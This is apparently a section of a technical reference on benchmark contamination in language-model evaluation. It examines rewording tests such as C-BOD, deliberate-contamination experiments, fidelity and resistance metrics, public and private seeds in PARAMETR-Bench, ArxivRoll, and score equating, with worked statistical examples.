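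Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The τ between rankings on the fixed and generated items was 0.57 for hallucination, 0.65 for over-refusal and −0.02 for safety. The paper gives no overall figure for privacy, but 33 of the 91 pairs change order in its main ranking of 14 models, which makes τ about 0.27.

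Deniz and colleagues found that the makeup of the aiXamine safety score and the choice of models explain the collapse of the safety ranking better than overfitting does. The score averages nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two use content-moderation classifiers, on which models that refuse a lot tend to score badly. With the seven refusal tests alone, τ rises to 0.67. The five Qwen 3.5 models took the bottom five of 24 places on the fixed test but finished between third and seventh on the new one. For ten models from other families, the full nine-test average agreed moderately with the new ranking (τ = 0.47).

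The safety scores call for some caution. The main results give Gemma 3 27B a safety rate of 85.5%, but a comparison of two automated judges gives it 13.5% under what should be the same judge. The paper does not explain this gap or the smaller ones for several other models.

For the privacy test, a program inserts invented names, phone numbers and other details into a document and puts the document into one of six kinds of prompt. It then searches the reply for those details. This check is mechanical, but it missed a phone number that Claude Haiku 4.5 had repeated with dashes. The kind of prompt made a large difference. GPT-5 mini never leaked a detail when it played a database agent with a strict privacy policy, but it leaked in 93.4% of cases when asked for a paraphrase.

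Some of these leaks may not be failures. In a published example, the user pastes in a medical message and asks for information from it, and the model's only other instruction is to be a helpful assistant. Many people would expect the model to comply. Three snapshots with different seeds ranked the models almost identically, with an average τ of 0.96, so the choice of invented details hardly affects the ranking. But all three used the same six kinds of prompt and the same rule for what counts as a leak, and a different mix of prompts could produce a different ranking.

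## Reworded questions, tested on deliberately contaminated models

Rewording is an easy way to make variants, because it needs no formula and the answer key stays the same. But a lower score on the new wording does not prove memorisation, so some researchers have deliberately trained a model on a test and checked whether rewording the questions removes the effect on its score.

### C-BOD: a significance test for rewording

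In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) used language models to reword the questions in MMLU and GPQA, leaving the answer options unchanged. Their method, the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector (C-BOD), flags a model as overfitted if it does significantly worse on the new wording.

A distortion parameter, µ, is meant to control how far the new wording departs from the old. It is the temperature of the model that rewords the questions, and raising it makes the model's choice of words more random. For MMLU, Claude 3.5 Haiku reworded the questions at µ = 0.5 and DeepSeek 3 did so at µ = 1.0, so the two versions differ in model as well as µ. On the paper's own measure of similarity, where 1 is the maximum, the questions reworded at µ = 0.5 were further from the originals on average (0.83) than those reworded at µ = 1.0 (0.88). On GPQA, where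 the same model did all the rewording, raising µ from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the similarity only from 0.954 to 0.942.

Each model answers both versions of every item. Suppose the results for 1,000 items are as follows:

| | Reworded version right | Reworded version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 760 | 60 |
| **Original wrong** | 35 | 145 |

The model scores 82% on the originals and 79.5% on the reworded items. C-BOD applies McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant items, those with different results on the two versions. Here *b* = 60 items went from right to wrong and *c* = 35 went from wrong to right. If the wording made no difference overall, *b* and *c* should be about equal. The test statistic is

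> χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 25² / 95 ≈ 6.6.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so C-BOD would flag this model. If *b* were 100 and *c* were 75, the model would still lose 25 items overall, but the statistic would be 3.6 and C-BOD would not flag it.

Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested 27 open models with up to 27 billion parameters and five closed models from OpenAI. At µ = 0.5, 22 of the open models and all five closed ones (84% of the total) did significantly worse on the reworded version of MMLU.

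The drops were small. The paper's headline figure of 2.75% is the average relative drop among only the open models with a significant result. Those models lost 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, with an average of 1.7. These figures come from the published counts of lost items, because a few of the published accuracies contradict the counts. The closed models lost 2.2 to 2.6 points, with GPT-4o falling from 83.9% to 81.5%. MMLU has so many items that even a loss of 0.7 points was significant.

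### Other reasons for a drop

Larger and more accurate open models tended to lose more accuracy on the reworded questions. Cohen-Inger and colleagues took this as a sign that high-scoring models depend more on the benchmark's exact phrasing.

Faulty rewording would produce the same pattern. Suppose 3% of the reworded questions no longer have a clear answer, so that every model has to guess among four options. The expected loss is then

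> 0.03 × (accuracy − 25%).

A model that scores 28% would lose 0.1 points and one that scores 90% would lose two. The actual losses are similar, at 0.02 points for Llama 1B, which scored 28.1%, and 2.2 points for GPT-5-mini, which scored 90.6%. The pattern also reverses among the closed models, where GPT-5-mini had the highest accuracy and the smallest relative drop.

Nobody knows whether the true rate of faulty rewordings is close to 3%. A language model checked every reworded question and found problems in 1 to 2% of them, which the team corrected. People also checked about a fifth of the MMLU items. But some examples printed in the paper still have problems. In one, "7 divided by the reciprocal of the larger integer" became "seven divided by the larger integer", which is a different calculation. Neither version has a solution in whole numbers, so the paper may have misquoted the original.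 In another, a question asking which option is "NOT a characteristic of bacteria" was changed to ask which one "fails to represent a defining trait of bacterial organisms". Bacteria have many characteristics that do not define them, so more than one option could now be right.

The second example is also harder to read. The team told the rewording model to match the original's readability and not to improve it, but a new version could still turn out clumsier by accident. Even a model that had never seen MMLU might lose a few marks on such questions.

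The GPQA results make this explanation more likely. Cohen-Inger and colleagues thought that overfitting did not yet strongly influence GPQA scores, because the benchmark was new and most models did badly on it. Yet Gemma 7B's score fell from 46.5% to 38.6% at the highest µ, a drop almost three times the largest on MMLU. If something other than overfitting caused that drop, it could have caused the smaller ones too. This evidence is limited because the GPQA test covered only six models, two of which scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

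### Measuring the effect of rewording alone

C-BOD has no clean model for comparison. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) subtracted the gap between a clean model's scores on original and reworded items. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, rewording alone produced a gap of about 21 points in clean models, according to the account of this work in *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026). After the correction, Xiao and Cheng found contamination that could distort the rankings in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark.

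Most commercial models have no clean version to compare with. Opoku and Banahene instead wrote new items that had never been public and reworded those as well. A model cannot have memorised either version, so any gap between its scores on the two comes from the rewording or from chance. They tested five open models on 200 items each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. None did significantly better on the public wording, and the differences ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points.

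That result does not contradict C-BOD, because 200 items are too few to detect a loss of two points. In simulations, the full procedure flagged even a ten-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits, mainly because there were only 60 and 40 new items, respectively, for comparison.

### Leaking five tests into ten models

The most direct way to find out what rewording achieves is to test the same model before and after contamination. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, started with 14 open models and kept the ten that passed three contamination checks. They looked for models that

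- gave unusually high probability even to the least predictable words in the test items
- found the published order of the items more probable than a shuffled order
- could fill in a hidden wrong answer option, which is hard to guess from the rest of the question.

The ten models had 3 to 34 billion parameters. Some may still have seen test items, since checks based on probability are unreliable and the third check does not work for GSM8K, which has no answer options. The other benchmarks were MMLU (1,000 items from 20 subjects), ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and RepliQA. RepliQA is the least likely of the five to have been seen, because its questions are about invented people, places and events, and it came out in December 2024, too late for these models to have trained on it.

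Sun and colleagues then contaminated each model with each benchmark in two ways, training it on every test item three times in both cases. The mild method mixed the test items with 20,000 ordinary training examples to imitate carelessness, while the intensive method used the test items alone to imitate cheating. The intensive method raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 points on MMLU and 38.4 on RepliQA.

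GPT-4o updated the questions in 20 ways. Sixteen were meant to keep the meaning. These included replacing words with synonyms, adding typing errors, translating the text, reordering the options, and combining several of these changes. The other four generated a new question from the old one. One ARC item asks which statement best describes the Sun's effect on the oceans, and the answer is that the Sun influences wave formation. The new questions generated from this item include one about the Moon and the tides and another about how solar radiation affects ocean currents and global climate.

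### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Some earlier studies called an update successful if a contaminated model scored lower on the new questions, but the score would also fall if the new questions were harder. Others checked whether the score returned to its level before contamination. Sun and colleagues point out that this can also mislead, since the model may match its earlier score by answering a different set of questions correctly.

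They therefore compare results item by item. Let *D* be the original test and *D′* the updated one, and let *M* be the clean model and *M′* the same model after training on *D*. *R*(*M*, *D*) is the list of results for *M* on *D*, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *H* is the share of places in which two such lists differ (the normalised Hamming distance). Then

> fidelity = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*), *R*(*M*, *D′*))
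>
> contamination resistance = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D′*), *R*(*M′*, *D′*)).

Fidelity compares the two tests using the clean model. Contamination resistance compares the two models using the updated test. Here is an invented example with five items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Contaminated model, original test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
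| Clean model, updated test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| Contaminated model, updated test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% |

Contamination raised the score from 40% to 100%, and the update brought it back to 40%. But the clean model solved items 1 and 2 on the original test, while the contaminated model solved items 4 and 5 on the updated test, so these two rows agree only on item 3. Fidelity is 3/5 because the clean model gets the same result on items 1, 3 and 4 in both versions. Contamination resistance is also 3/5 because training on the original test didn't change the results for items 2, 3 and 5 of the updated test.

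It is easy to do well on one of the two measures alone. An unchanged test always has a fidelity of 1. Replacing a mathematics test with history questions would probably give high resistance, but the new test would no longer measure mathematics.

### What 20 kinds of update achieved

The table shows results for some of the updates, averaged over the ten models. Resistance is for the intensive recipe.

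| Update | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance | RepliQA fidelity | RepliQA resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.597 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 | 0.964 | 0.688 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.855 | 0.962 | 0.959 |
| ITD | 0.836 | 0.877 | 0.963 | 0.727 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.889 | 0.957 | 0.803 |
| New question on related facts | 0.655 | 0.965 | not tested | not tested |

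ITD adds an introductory scenario to the question and rewords both the question and any answer options. MPA does the same, and also adds a wrong option and shuffles the options.

No update meant to preserve meaning had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks. The four kinds of newly generated question had significantly higher resistance on both benchmarks Sun and colleagues tried them on, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. But their fidelity on MMLU was only 0.66 to 0.70. If a model scores 65% on each of two unrelated tests, its results will agree on about 55% of item pairs by chance (0.65² + 0.35²), so 0.66 is not very high.

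Some of the updates changed the question more than intended. An ARC question about the products of a simple acid-base reaction became one about how that reaction compares with others of its kind. The MPA version of the TruthfulQA question "At what age can you vote?" specifies the United States, which makes the original answer wrong.

A significant improvement on all five benchmarks is a demanding standard. ITD had higher resistance than the unchanged test on every benchmark under both recipes, by 0.014 to 0.130, but some of these differences were not significant. With only ten models, a small real improvement can easily fall short of significance. Rewording may therefore have some effect, but for most benchmarks it was too small to make a leaked test trustworthy again.

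Translating RepliQA is the exception. After the intensive recipe, about 40% of results changed on the original questions, but only 4% changed on the Chinese versions. The models had memorised the answers in English and could hardly use them in Chinese. On MMLU, translation made almost no difference. Perhaps the datasets differ because a model can answer questions about RepliQA's invented facts only from memory, whereas training on MMLU may also teach real facts or the answer format, which could help in any language.

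The fidelity of 0.962 for the Chinese version of RepliQA is less impressive than it looks, because a model that fails every question in both languages has perfect fidelity, and the clean models got almost every question wrong. Yi-1.5-34B, for example, gained 92.9 points from the intensive recipe, so it cannot have scored more than 7.1% before. The clean models apparently did so badly because they had to answer without the invented documents that contain the facts. Translation clearly blocked the leaked answers, but this experiment cannot show whether the translated test measures the same ability as the original.

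### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Fidelity can be low even when an update changes nothing important. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of two equally difficult versions of an item, and the two results are independent. The chance that they agree is

> 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

This is about the same as MPA's fidelity on MMLU. An update could therefore preserve both the difficulty and the skill being tested and still appear to have low fidelity.

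The example probably exaggerates the problem for MMLU. For multiple-choice tests, Sun and colleagues took the option that the model rated most probable, so asking the same question twice would give the same answer. One of their updates, which puts a meaningless web link in front of the question, gives a rough idea of how much results vary. The link should not affect the answer, but fidelity was 0.948 on MMLU and 0.885 on GSM8K. Replacing words with synonyms gave a fidelity of 0.935 on MMLU, which is close enough to 0.948 to be no cause for concern. The same kind of instability cannot entirely explain a figure as low as 0.66, although a larger change in the text may also make results more variable.

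In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured the noise directly. They gave a small model GSM8K's test questions in two rounds, asking each question once per round with the same wording and letting the model choose its words with some randomness. The results differed between rounds for 19% of the questions. When they asked each question 50 times per round and compared the shares of correct answers, the average difference was only four percentage points.

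They used this more precise measure to study ways of suppressing memorised answers while a model writes its reply. One method, LNE-blocking, seemed to work very well, because it brought a contaminated model's average accuracy to within about two points of the clean model's. But the chance of solving an individual question still differed by 19 points on average. Some questions remained too easy for the contaminated model, and others had become too hard:

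> effect on average accuracy: 10.4 − 8.4 ≈ 2 points
>
> average difference per question: 10.4 + 8.4 ≈ 19 points

Noise accounts for only about four of those 19 points, so accuracy really can return to normal without the individual results doing so.

Hou and colleagues also dealt with the problem that makes RepliQA's fidelity hard to interpret. If a clean model fails most questions, a method that makes the contaminated model fail every question will match it on most of them. Averaged over all questions, this method came closer to the clean model than the untreated contaminated model did. Hou and colleagues therefore grouped the questions by how often the clean model solved them and weighted each group equally, which ranked this method last. The same grouping would make fidelity more informative for a very hard test.

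An evaluator also doesn't need high fidelity to measure average ability. GSM1k's questions don't match GSM8K's one for one, but they can still give a fair estimate of how well a model does grade-school arithmetic. Agreement on individual items matters more when the evaluator wants to know which kinds of question a model gets wrong.

### Training changes more than memory

Contamination resistance has a similar weakness, because training on a test can change results for reasons other than memorisation. On the unchanged MMLU items, the intensive recipe changed 14.8% of results and raised accuracy by 8.8 points, so about 11.8% of results went from wrong to right and 3.0% went from right to wrong. Memorising the correct answers cannot explain these new errors. On GSM8K, the mild recipe changed 25.2% of results, more than a quarter of them from right to wrong.

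Even an ideal update would therefore have a resistance below 1. Sun and colleagues checked for general damage by measuring how well each model predicted ordinary text after the training. Most models did about as well as before, but a few did worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, the intensive recipe on RepliQA raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.2 to 15.1.

A control group of items held out of training can separate these effects. Opoku and Banahene took 200 GSM8K items and trained a model on 100 of them in their public wording, mixed with other material. They measured the effect of the leak as the change in accuracy on those 100 items minus the change on the 100 held-out ones. In the first run, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the held-out items fell by nine points.

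They trained four small models this way, four times each. On average, the leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the wording the models had trained on and by 19 points on rewordings they had never seen. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore carried over to the reworded items, although the 95% interval is wide, from half to slightly more than all of it. Comparing the two versions of the test would show a gap of only six points. For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the gain was 18 points on the leaked wording and 21 on the rewordings, so the comparison would have shown no sign of a leak.

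C-BOD could miss contamination for the same reason. Its second weakness is that it leaves the answer options unchanged. When Opoku and Banahene trained a model on ARC questions together with the text of the right option, accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions and 51 on versions with only the question reworded. When they reworded the options as well, the gain was about 20 points. This result comes from a single small model, but it is easy to explain, because a model that has memorised the text of the right option can recognise it however the question is worded.

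Memorising a question does not always help a model this much with other wordings. *Hubble* (2025) reports that a model that saw reworded MMLU items during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, could not answer the original questions. That model had seen only a handful of test items among a huge amount of other text, whereas Opoku and Banahene's models trained three times on a small dataset. How much memorising helps with other wordings may depend on when the model sees the items and how often.

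### Do seeded variants resist better?

Sun and colleagues' 20 updates did not include templates with new numbers, so their results do not settle whether seeded variants work. Unlike rewording, new numbers change the correct answer, so a model cannot rely on a memorised answer, although it can still use a memorised method.

The most direct test of a change of seed comes from *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark of program-generated reasoning problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.1% on items from one seed, and 57.4% on the same items after training on items from a different seed. Training the same model on the test items of GSM8K and MATH raised its scores on them to 99.1% and 97.8%. The new seed therefore kept the model from reaching a near-perfect score by memorising answers, but its score still rose by 21 points.

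*BeyondBench* treats that rise as real learning, arguing that a model can improve on new items only by learning to solve them. That may be partly true, but template-level learning would produce the same result. To tell the two apart, the evaluator would need to test the trained model on problems that require the same skills but come from different templates. *Soft Contamination* gives a reason for caution. After training on reworded test items, Qwen3-8B also improved on items from the same benchmark that it had not trained on. It scored 68.9% on them, compared with 59.0% after similar training without the test items.

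Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, came closer to testing a leaked core set with altered items. They put five copies of GSM8K's test set near the start of 25 billion tokens of further training for four small models, and trained matching models without the leak. By the end of this training, the leak made almost no difference to GSM8K scores. The difference returned when they trained the models further on GSM8K's separate training problems, after which most of the contaminated models scored more than two points higher than the clean ones.

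They also tested the models on GSMPlus, a fixed set of altered GSM8K problems. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, the leak raised scores on GSM8K but hardly at all on GSMPlus. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, the contaminated models led on both, but by less on GSMPlus.

Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret the lead on GSMPlus as a real improvement in ability. However, GSMPlus problems are edited versions of the leaked GSM8K problems, so the models may have reused solution methods from the leak. The coding results are better evidence for a real improvement. Kocyigit and Yildirim leaked the MBPP programming tasks, and after reinforcement learning the contaminated models also had a small lead on HumanEval, whose tasks are not edited copies of MBPP's. All these leads are only a few points, and the published margins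 of error do not include the variation between training runs.

In the earlier DyCodeEval experiment, training on the original programming tasks did not improve results on versions with new stories, so the effect seems to vary with the task and the kind of training. Nobody appears to have trained a model on a core set and then measured, item by item, how its results changed on seeded numerical variants of the same items. Such an experiment should give the model several attempts at each variant, and should include a second copy of the model trained the same way on unrelated problems, as well as an independently written test such as GSM1k. If training on the core raised scores on the variants but not on the independent test, that would be good evidence of template-level learning. If it raised both by the same amount, the model would more likely have become better at arithmetic.

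## PARAMETR-Bench and ArxivRoll: published and withheld versions of one test

A generator can produce one set of variants to publish and another to keep private. If the two sets are equally hard and a model trained after publication does better on the published one, the model has probably seen that set. PARAMETR-Bench makes this comparison with two sets of seeds for the same generator. ArxivRoll makes a looser comparison, between scores on well-known public benchmarks and scores on private questions made from new research papers.

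### Grading criteria from the same generator

*PARAMETR-Bench* (Theiner, 2026) describes a program that generates data-analysis problems in physics for AI agents, which can run Python code, read files and look at images before they answer. In one of the four tasks, the agent uses the spectra of invented galaxies to measure their redshifts, which show how fast they are moving away. It then works out distances from the brightness of pulsating stars and combines them with the redshifts to estimate the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding. The generator draws a new value for the constant each time, from a range centred away from the real one, so an agent that repeats the textbook figure will usually be wrong.

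Unlike an arithmetic problem, an analysis like this has dozens of intermediate results to check, and they all change with the seed. Theiner therefore wrote the grading criteria as templates too. One criterion is that the agent found a certain redshift for a certain galaxy, or a value within a narrow interval around it. The generator can fill in these details because it used the redshifts to produce the spectra. In a published example, the galaxy is GID075008 and its redshift must lie between 0.02928 and 0.03028. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then marks each criterion as passed or failed. The scores changed little when Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite marked the same responses, although the two models could share a bias.

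Criteria that check results also leave room for methods the author did not foresee. In one instance of a particle-physics task, Gemini 3.1 Pro never opened the image showing the detector's layout and instead worked out the layout from the data. The drawback is that a mistake in the generator affects both the data and the criteria of every instance, and nobody reviews the instances individually.

### A deliberate leak

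Theiner put everything for seeds 10 to 13 on Hugging Face, including the input files, the prompts and the completed criteria with the correct answers, in the hope that developers will collect them from the web and train on them. Theiner kept another four seeds private. Both sets come from the same code at the same difficulty setting, so a model that has seen neither should do about equally well on both.

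The baseline dates from the end of May 2026 and covers Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model attempted all four tasks with each of the four seeds in a set, for 16 task instances per set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at roughly 50 to 70%, so a leak could still raise the scores of later models. No later result had appeared by early December 2026. Theiner plans to repeat the test about a year after the baseline.

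With so few seeds, one set may be easier than the other by chance. An evaluator can partly correct for this by using the 2026 models as a baseline and subtracting their public-private difference from that of a later model. If the public instances happened to be three points easier for every model, the subtraction would remove those three points. It would not remove chance differences that affect only one model.

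A clear advantage on the public seeds would be good evidence of a leak, but finding no advantage would prove much less, although Theiner considers the experiment informative either way. Developers may never have collected the files, or may have filtered them out. The files may also have appeared too few times in training for the model to memorise them. An open model with published training data, such as Soofi S, would be a better subject, since an outsider could check whether the files were in that data.

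The private set is also not perfectly private. As with GSM1k, the developers of closed models received the data during testing. Because the generator is public, anyone could run it on every seed from 0 to 9,999 and train on the results, so private seeds should come from a range too large to search this way.

### Why 1,900 criteria are not 1,900 observations

Suppose a later model gets 80% on the public set and 75% on the private one. To detect a difference of this size, an evaluator needs

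> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

independent items in each group. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real.

The roughly 1,900 graded criteria in each PARAMETR-Bench set are not independent. They come from 16 task instances, with about 119 criteria each, and an agent tends to pass or fail the criteria in an instance together. For example, if an agent's program for measuring redshifts has a bug, the agent will probably get every galaxy in that instance wrong, so one mistake will be counted many times.

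The formula for clustered data that applied to the templates of GSM-Symbolic works here too. If *ρ* is the correlation between two criteria in the same instance, the effective number of independent observations is

> 1,900 ÷ (1 + 118 × *ρ*).

| Correlation within an instance | Effective number of observations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 |

The true correlation is unknown. Both sets contain the same four tasks, so the only correlation that matters is what remains after accounting for differences between tasks. Even if that correlation were 0.1, Theiner would need about 117 task instances in each set, instead of 16, to reach the equivalent of 1,090 independent items.

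A simpler and safer method is to treat the score on each instance as one observation. If scores on different instances of the same task have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between the sets is

> 20 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 7 points,

and the smallest difference that the test could detect with 80% power is about 2.8 times that, or 20 points. An agent that remembered most of the published answers might well gain that much. A leak worth five points would usually go unnoticed. Generating more instances costs almost nothing, but running agents on them is expensive, and Theiner paid for the tests as an independent researcher.

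### ArxivRoll: use once, then publish

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes ArxivRoll, a framework that uses each private test only once. Every six months, a program makes new questions from recent papers in eight fields on arXiv, the website where researchers post papers before publication. After testing the models, Liang and colleagues mark the questions as expired and publish them so that others can check the results. From then on, the questions count as a public benchmark.

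The program makes three kinds of question. In the first, the model must put the shuffled sentences of a passage back in order. In the second, it must work out where removed sentences belong. In the third, it must identify the sentence that comes after a passage. No expert has to write an answer key, because the original paper supplies the answers.

To measure overestimation, Liang and colleagues match a public benchmark with a private one from the same field and compute

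> 2 × (public accuracy − private accuracy) ÷ (public accuracy + private accuracy).

A model that scores 60% on the public test and 30% on the private one gets 2 × 30 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.67. ArxivRoll averages this over the matched pairs and adds a similar term for benchmarks without a counterpart. The table shows the result for seven of the 14 models, next to their accuracy at ordering sentences from computer science papers.

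| Model | Overestimation score | Accuracy at ordering sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.41 | 20.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.27 | 6.3% |
| Phi-1 | 1.21 | 5.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.14 | 7.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.07 | 19.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.74 | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 31.4% |

Liang and colleagues describe the highest scores as overestimation of more than 100%, but all five models with an overestimation score above 1 did worse than guessing on the sentence-ordering questions. Each question has four options, so a model that merely lacks the ability should score about 25%, and one that scores 6% is probably failing to give its answer in the expected form. The team cut off every reply after 50 tokens and accepted only exact matches, which would penalise any model that explains its reasoning before answering. Phi-4-Reasoning, which is trained to reason at length, got 2.0%, and Qwen3-14B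 got 4.7% although the smaller Qwen3-8B got 31.0%.

These failures raise the overestimation score. A model with 70% on the public benchmark gets a score of 0.95 if it guesses on the private one, and 1.68 if its answer format reduces its private result to 6%. Even the 0.95 need not mean any inflation, because a model may know enough economics to deserve its 70% and still be bad at reassembling paragraphs. The public and private tests cover the same field but test different skills, so the difference between their results includes a large difficulty shift of unknown size.

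The private scores are more reliable as a ranking. Their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' replies, was between 0.61 and 0.76, depending on the type of question. When the team generated the computer science questions 32 times from the same papers, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B had a standard deviation of less than one point. The random choices therefore have little effect on the score, though the experiment does not show that questions from next year's papers will be equally hard. The rankings of the commercial models are also imprecise. Judging from their percentages, these models were tested on only about 42 sentence-ordering questions in computer science, which gives a standard error of nearly eight points.

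### How shared items link two editions

If every edition of a test uses new questions, scores could rise from one edition to the next because the models are better or because the questions are easier. Exam boards have the same problem, because they cannot reuse last year's paper once pupils have seen it. One solution is common-item equating, in which two editions share some items, and results on those items show how the editions compare in difficulty. In a benchmark with a fixed core, the core can serve as the shared items.

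Suppose one group of models is tested on edition A in 2025 and another on edition B in 2026. Each edition contains the same core plus its own new items.

| | Core items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models, edition A | 60% | 58% |
| 2026 models, edition B | 70% | 62% |

The 2026 models seem only four points better on the new items, but they are ten points better on the core, where both groups answered the same questions. If they had the same ten-point advantage on edition A's new items, they would have scored about 68%. They scored 62% on edition B's new items, so those items are about six points harder. The evaluator therefore adds six points to every score on edition B's new items, and a 2026 model with 65% gets 71% on edition A's scale.

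This assumes that a ten-point lead on the core means a ten-point lead on the new items, an assumption that fails when scores approach 100%. Exam boards often handle this with statistical models based on the odds of a right answer.

A leak in the core makes the link inaccurate. If four of the ten points came from leaked core items, the 2026 models really improved by only six points. They would have scored 64% on the new items of edition A, so edition B is only two points harder, and the model with 65% should get 67%, four points less than the evaluator gave it. Every other model that takes edition B also gets four points too many, even one whose training data didn't include the core. If the evaluator then links edition C to edition B in the same way, a further leak adds to the error.

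Exam boards guard against this by checking each shared item individually. If most items become 10 points easier for the later group and a few become 40 points easier, those few have probably leaked, and the board stops using them to link the scores. The check fails if the whole core leaks at once, as GPQA did into the training data of Soofi S.

Evaluators can also run an old open model on both editions, a check that exam boards can't make with pupils because pupils keep learning between papers, while the model's weights stay fixed. If the model's training ended before either edition appeared, the difference in its scores estimates the difference in difficulty without using the core. The model must be good enough to get a fair share of the items right, which GPT-2 was not in the GSM1k study. ArxivRoll can use a similar method, since Liang and colleagues also compute their measure from models'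 ranks, which they consider comparable between editions if the set of models stays the same.

Equating matters less for seeded variants than for ArxivRoll, because two large snapshots differ in difficulty only by chance as long as the templates and number ranges stay the same. Equating becomes necessary when the evaluator adds or retires templates or changes the ranges.

Al-Lawati and colleagues objected in 2026 that constant renewal leaves no baseline for comparison over time. They added that developers soon absorb each new release into their training data, so no edition lasts long enough to become a new baseline. The lack of a baseline is a strong objection to tests that replace everything, but a much weaker one to a test that keeps a core or reruns old models.

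Al-Lawati and colleagues propose protecting the fixed test by publishing, in place of its text, the intermediate numbers that a model computes after reading each question. Another model could continue from these numbers and answer, but would have no text to train on. They have not tested the full method, which needs a reliable translation between the internal numbers of different models, and they acknowledge that attackers can recover the text from some types of model. An outside evaluator would also need access to a model's internals, which commercial services do not normally give.

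### When a new seed is not a new test

Comparing scores on public and private seeds reveals whether a model remembers particular items, but not whether it has learned the template behind them, because a model that has learned the template does equally well on both sets. PARAMETR-Bench's code is public, so a developer could generate thousands of instances and train a model on them. That model might then score 90% on both the public and private seeds, with no difference to indicate that it had trained on the benchmark's templates.

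A new seed does not guarantee a new item. The honey problem at the start of this reference has six possible box sizes and 60 possible combinations of full boxes and boxes sold, which makes 360 different sets of numbers. If a model has trained on 1,000 random variants, about 93% of fresh ones will repeat a set of numbers it has already seen.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLiD*, found this kind of repetition in their own experiments. They used reinforcement learning to train models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In a version played from images, they kept 128 seeds for the benchmark and allowed 65,535 others for training. But a six-by-six board with one box limits variety, and the training seeds produced only 21,495 different boards, including 104 of the 124 different boards in the benchmark.

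The team then collected 1,024 boards that did not exactly match any training board. Success rates on these boards were 4.7 to 7.9 points lower than on the benchmark. For models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the rate fell from 83.7% to 76.7%. The models may have memorised training boards, but the new boards may also be harder. The team discarded 4,828 of 5,881 candidates to find them, which left layouts the generator seldom produces. Chen and colleagues therefore do not attribute the drop to memorisation. Of the new boards, 728 are rotations or mirror images of training boards, so even this set is not wholly new.

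### From new levels to new templates

Researchers who train game-playing agents studied this problem before it became important for language models. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a seeded generator builds every level. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new levels. With small training sets, the agents did much better on familiar levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

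In another experiment, the agents played the same levels in the same order every time. Their scores on this fixed sequence improved steadily, and they became competent at the first several levels of most games. But when Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, the results showed that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the game.

The number of levels needed depends on how varied the generator's output is. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), about 1,000 training levels were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, while Procgen needed more than 10,000. A template with a few numerical blanks is probably closer to MiniGrid, so a model might learn it from far fewer examples, though no one has established the number for word problems.

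Cobbe and colleagues welcomed a closed gap because it meant the agent had learned to play the game and not just particular levels. For a benchmark's author, a closed gap is ambiguous. An agent that can play any level of one maze game has learned something real, but its high score does not establish whether it can find its way through other mazes. In *BeyondBench*, training on one seed raised a model's accuracy on another by 21 points, which left the same question open. *Soft Contamination* calls the narrow case "shallow" generalisation, which extends to items from the same distribution and items with the same meaning, but no further.

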